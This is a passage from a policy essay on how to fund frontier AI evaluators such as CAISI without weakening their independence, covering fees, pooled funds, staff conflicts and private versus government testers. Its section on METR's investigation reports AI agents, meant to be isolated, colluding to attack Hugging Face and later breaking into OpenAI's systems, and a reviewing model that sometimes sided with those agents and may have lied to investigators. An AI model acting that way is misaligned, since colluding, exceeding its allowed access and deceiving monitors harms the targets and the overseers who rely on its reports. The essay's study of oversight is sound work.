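Khan thinks that at around $100 million a year, expert staff would be the scarcest resource, followed by secure computing for classified work. Running tests on a finished model costs much less than training one. She also argues that with about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to organise than a new industry of private assessors.

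CAISI is far from that budget. Even the higher estimate of its current funding is only $15 million a year, which includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer. A procedural rule has kept the House bill's authorisation at $20 million. If Congress later approved $100 million, it could withdraw the money the following year, so the Federation of American Scientists recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line.

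Voters and legislators might defend that line without help from developers. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice in November 2026, and more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, according to Lau and colleagues. Public concern offers broader support than five companies would, but it may fade when news coverage declines. Drug companies, by contrast, kept pressing for faster reviews even when few voters were thinking about the FDA.

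Any of these options needs a law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing uncertain, with a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate but would struggle to survive a veto. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

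Wiblin suggests adding AI measures to bills that Congress has to pass anyway. A larger appropriation fits that route best, because the yearly spending bills already fund the Commerce Department. A levy on developers would be harder to attach because it would need rules on who pays, how to divide the cost and whether CAISI may keep the money, and the companies could oppose each rule.

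## Would fees weaken the independence of frontier model evaluators?

Developers' money could give an evaluator steadier funding but also make it less willing to criticise them. Studies in other industries found that bond ratings rose after borrowers began paying for them, and that pollution auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when factories stopped choosing and paying them. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study in AI, such as comparing the findings of paid and unpaid evaluators who tested the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, found little evidence on alternatives to charging the audited company and recommended none of them.

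Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, generally charges its clients a market rate, according to its publication *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents, is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies. Comparing their results would show little about whether fees weaken independence, because the two organizations test for different things.

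### Softer verdicts

An FDA review ends in approval or rejection, but an AI evaluator usually describes what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, so an evaluation can be lenient even if every statement in it is true. Evaluators have to try different instructions and tools to find out the full extent of a model's abilities, and they can stop early. Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards if a model can complete 25 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 12 per cent after two days of this work and 30 per cent after two weeks. An evaluator who stops after two days reports an accurate figure, and the developer releases the model without the stronger safeguards.

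If fees weakened evaluators' independence, outsiders might not notice for years. Researchers can check drug reviews by counting the drugs that are later withdrawn, but the disasters that frontier evaluators worry about are rare, so a model that has caused none may still have been unsafe.

The obvious precaution is to pay the evaluator the same amount whatever it finds. Apollo follows that rule, and Brundage and colleagues support it but think it isn't enough, because an evaluator may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report. For example, suppose a private verifier expects a contract worth $5 million a year to last four more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10 per cent to 40 per cent, it costs the verifier an expected $6 million, although no clause ties its pay to the result.

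A public office funded by an assessment would not face that loss, since developers would owe the same amount after a critical report. To punish the office, they would have to persuade legislators or its political leaders to act, which is slower and more visible than switching evaluators. The FRONTIER Act lets developers choose their verifiers, so those verifiers would be more exposed to pressure from developers than New York's office.

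### Deadlines and the choice of tests

Drug companies negotiated the FDA's review deadlines together with their fees. AI developers who paid for testing could also ask for deadlines, and they would want ones that suited their release schedules. An evaluator with 90 days of tests and a 60-day deadline would have to drop or shorten a third of the work. It would be tempted to cut the slowest tests first, such as trials of whether a model helps beginners do dangerous laboratory work.

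Developers already have much of this power without paying fees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any test that uses non-public information. They also often change their systems without giving outsiders early access to update their assessments.

No study has linked hurried AI evaluations to later harm, though Carpenter's study found such a link for drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline. Evaluators could make a similar study possible by recording how many days they had before each release and then retesting some of the models without a time limit.

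Payers could also influence which risks an evaluator studies, even if every result is accurate. Outside testers now concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception. They seldom see how a company makes safety decisions or what it does with models it uses only internally, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Fees cannot explain that gap, since METR takes none. But if developers negotiated an evaluator's goals every few years, they would probably ask for quicker tests of new releases before inspections of their own management. At the FDA in the 1990s, staff moved toward the work that companies paid for, and other programmes shrank.

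Developers are already helping to write the test methods. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design outside evaluations, which the company hopes will inform emerging standards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, described how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them. Governments have begun to publish guidance too. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, issued a best-practice document.

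Industry guidance may well be good, because developers know more about their models than anyone else. Khan accepts that a public evaluator needs their help. Her concern is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to speed up AI development, which has no agreed measure. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop one with the companies, using data they supply. She argues that whoever defines the measure decides what counts as dangerous, so under this plan a neutral law would rest on industry benchmarks. She wants the public body to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over their content. These steps would work whether taxpayers or developers funded the body.

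### Staff who come from the labs

Khan considers a revolving door close to unavoidable, because few people outside the frontier companies have the expertise an evaluator needs. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that METR competes with those companies for staff and that their rising pay limits its hiring. An evaluator that can't match their salaries will lose people to the companies it tests, and the prospect of working at one of them may influence some of its staff.

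Company shares are a further difficulty because many experts own a stake in a developer they used to work for and can't easily sell it while the company remains private. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in its evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings. They also recommend a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. Where that would be too restrictive, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task.

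The compromise reflects how few people do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised evaluation organisations and government institutes employ a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. If 40 of 300 such people changed sides each year, a one-year waiting period would keep about 13 per cent of the workforce idle.

Fees could help here by letting an evaluator pay enough to keep its staff. They could also make matters worse if regular negotiations brought officials and companies into closer contact. METR has faced the problem without any fees. Barnes once wrote that it was open to donations from individual lab employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of frontier companies.

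### METR's investigation of OpenAI

An evaluator that charges nothing still needs a developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. Brundage and colleagues warn that testers may hold back findings that could jeopardize their access to the next model. The best-documented case is METR's 2026 investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a cyber test, cooperated to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

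Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR took no payment but accepted free credits to run OpenAI's models. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

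OpenAI controlled a good deal of what they could examine and publish:

- It limited the inquiry to 26 June to 13 July. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems fell outside those dates.
- It could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms.
- It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. The investigators had used more than a hundred in a confidential version.
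- It commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They said these considerations affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to those conclusions except where the report noted it.

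But the terms did leave room for criticism. The report was embarrassing for OpenAI because it described about 700 agents joining the attack. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and noted gaps. They used about 285 transcripts of agents' work on the first two visits, and OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 for the third. Outsiders have only the published report, so they cannot tell how it would have differed under other terms.

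The credits were probably the easiest form of support to replace. A developer's $20 million share of a $100 million levy would cover the computing for fifty such investigations. But the investigators also needed OpenAI to raise the limit on their use of its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (word fragments) a minute and to hand over confidential transcripts, and even a well-funded evaluator would have had to ask for both.

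The free computing also affected the investigators' method. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. The investigators found that it sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. With more money they could have paid to use a competitor's model, but OpenAI might have refused to let it read the company's records.

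An evaluator that charges developers but can demand their records might well be more independent than one that charges nothing and works only by invitation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after serious incidents. A law that sets fees could also give evaluators that power. The FDA does not approve a drug if the company withholds its trial data, and Brundage and colleagues would similarly have auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a developer refuses access without good reason.

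### Five payers or several hundred

If n companies pay equal shares and one leaves, the regulator loses 1/n of its fee income and would have to raise each remaining company's bill by 1/(n − 1) to replace it. The table compares five AI developers with 400 drug companies, a round number for several hundred.

| Payers | Fee income lost when one leaves | Increase in the others' bills |
|---|---|---|
| 400 equal payers | 0.25% | 0.25% |
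| 5 equal payers | 20% | 25% |
| 5 payers, and the one paying half leaves | 50% | 100% |

Washington Mutual supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue when the agency failed to act against it. Even if five AI developers funded an evaluator in equal shares, each would supply 20 per cent of its revenue.

How much that matters depends on whether a developer can leave its evaluator. It can quickly decline a voluntary test or drop a private verifier. It could escape a federal assessment only by shrinking below the size threshold or stopping the covered work in the United States, and no leading developer is likely to do either over a $20 million bill. Two developers might merge, though, and leave the same office with four payers. Under New York's system, the remaining companies would cover the shortfall.

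Other professions commonly treat a client as a threat to independence when it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could meet that limit with so few frontier developers to serve. The share of income that must come from elsewhere is

1 − n × c

where n is the number of equal payers and c is the limit for each. With five developers and a limit of 15 per cent, a quarter of the evaluator's income has to come from other sources. At 10 per cent, half does. For an office with a budget of $100 million, that means $25 million to $50 million a year in tax money, which is more than CAISI receives now. A private auditor could reach the limit by taking other clients, such as companies that make less advanced AI.

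### What each safeguard would fix

Each of these designs deals with some of the problems and has costs of its own.

| Design | What it would fix | What it would cost or leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment owed whatever the result | No payer can reward a good verdict | Payers can still lobby over the total |
| Pooled fund | Evaluators have no direct client | Someone must run the fund, and voluntary members can quit |
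| Evaluators assigned by a third party | Developers can't shop for a lenient one | Few teams are qualified for each kind of test |
| Back-checks | They can expose habitually soft testing | A second team needs access, computing and time |
| Taxpayer floor | Each developer supplies a smaller share | The evaluator depends more on Congress |
| Public reporting | Outsiders can question weak tests | Some details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets |
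| Goals set without payers in the room | Developers have less say over tests and deadlines | The evaluator loses expertise and perhaps political support |

The most detailed plan is for a pooled fund. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that leading companies each contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that the top companies each spend $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, and five would raise $50 million to $250 million in total. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with one company for too long.

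Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly but also let the companies choose who writes its rules. Khan warns that a body that gives out grants influences which methods and testers succeed, and this fund would too. Capital spending is also an awkward base for the charge, because a developer that rents its computing may have little of it, while a company that builds data centres mainly for its customers has a lot. Basing the charge on total AI spending, including rent, would be fairer.

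Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be harder in AI because evaluators specialise. SecureBio works on biological risks and Apollo on deception, so a lottery could send a developer an evaluator with the wrong skills. Random assignment would be more practical within each specialty, once each had several competent teams. Until then, the assigning body could at least choose each developer's evaluator, even if it had few options.

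Back-checks would also need changing. In the earlier hacking example, suppose the evaluator reported success on 12 of 100 tasks, and a more thorough team repeated 20 of them and succeeded on 6. The success rates are 12 and 30 per cent, but because so few tasks were repeated, the standard error of the difference is about 11 percentage points, and the 18-point gap could be chance. Pooling the same check over ten evaluations would cut the standard error to about 3.4 points, making an 18-point gap hard to attribute to chance. A regulator could therefore use small back-checks to catch an evaluator that habitually stops early, but it would have to repeat most of a test to challenge a single verdict.

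Publishing results costs less. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Current practice falls well short of that. Brundage and colleagues found that contracts are usually confidential and that developers sometimes don't even name the outside testers. OpenAI has published some of the confidentiality and publication terms it sets for testers. Disclosure would have limited value if developers could still decide what counts as confidential.

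The last row of the table is the hardest trade-off. Drug companies defended the FDA's review budget partly because they had negotiated what the money would deliver. If AI developers had no say over an evaluator's goals, they would have less influence over its judgement but less reason to defend its budget. A guaranteed minimum of taxpayer funding would make their support less necessary. Congress could also hear developers' technical advice in public, alongside everyone else's, without letting them negotiate the terms.

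Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers pay for audits, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. This works best for ordinary losses, because an insurer never owes more than its policy limit and so has little financial reason to fund research on a catastrophe far larger than that. Koivula and Tlaie note that the global scale of possible AI harms makes them harder to insure than car accidents.

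### Private verifiers or government testers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that several private bodies should compete to certify developers. They could compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Government would authorise and oversee the bodies, and participation would be voluntary for developers. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers cause by misusing their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that supports independent verification.

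He mainly argues that nobody yet knows how to govern frontier AI, so a country should try several methods at once. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he also objects to it on political grounds. Private bodies could raise pay or replace a failed method without waiting for Congress.

The legal protection may be equally useful to a developer whichever body grants it. If a strict body demands six months of extra safety work and a lenient one demands none, a developer that wants only the protection will choose the lenient one. American banks could similarly choose their supervisor before 2008. Ball recognises the danger of a race to the bottom and proposes safeguards against it, including government oversight of the private bodies. But to tell a lenient body from an efficient one, officials would need much of the expertise that Ball doubts a central regulator could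 use quickly enough.

Khan thinks government testers deserve serious consideration. She argues that private assessors make sense when there are too many assessments for officials to handle. The federal government uses private assessors to check the security of cloud computing services. She thinks frontier AI has too few developers to need them, and that government teams could be harder to capture, since the firms they test would not be paying them directly. Government teams could also work more closely with classified information. She accepts that a mix of the two may become reasonable if the number of models grows.

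A president can control government testers more easily than private ones. When the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, a private verifier could have kept publishing if its contracts allowed it. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether one expects more pressure from developers or from the government, and funding through fees or taxes would not settle it.

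*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a middle course in which private auditors answer to a non-profit supervisor modelled on the American audit board. Ball and Fathom's Bri Treece are among its many listed authors, though according to the paper, being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. The supervisor could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. This oversight would limit the advantage of lenient certifiers, but the model is politically vulnerable. The American audit board began relaxing its rules in 2026, after the SEC replaced the board's leadership.

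The case for government testers is stronger for the most dangerous capabilities, because few models are involved, the relevant knowledge is often secret, and a lenient evaluation could do the most damage. Private evaluators can cover more subjects and provide a check when an administration silences its own testing office. In either case, the developer should not choose the testers.

California may provide some of the missing evidence. In August 2026 its legislature passed SB 813, which directs a state agency to certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The European Union instead appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June. If California's verifiers and a government institute test the same models, researchers could compare their findings. The comparison would be most useful if both published what they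 tested, how long they had and who paid them.
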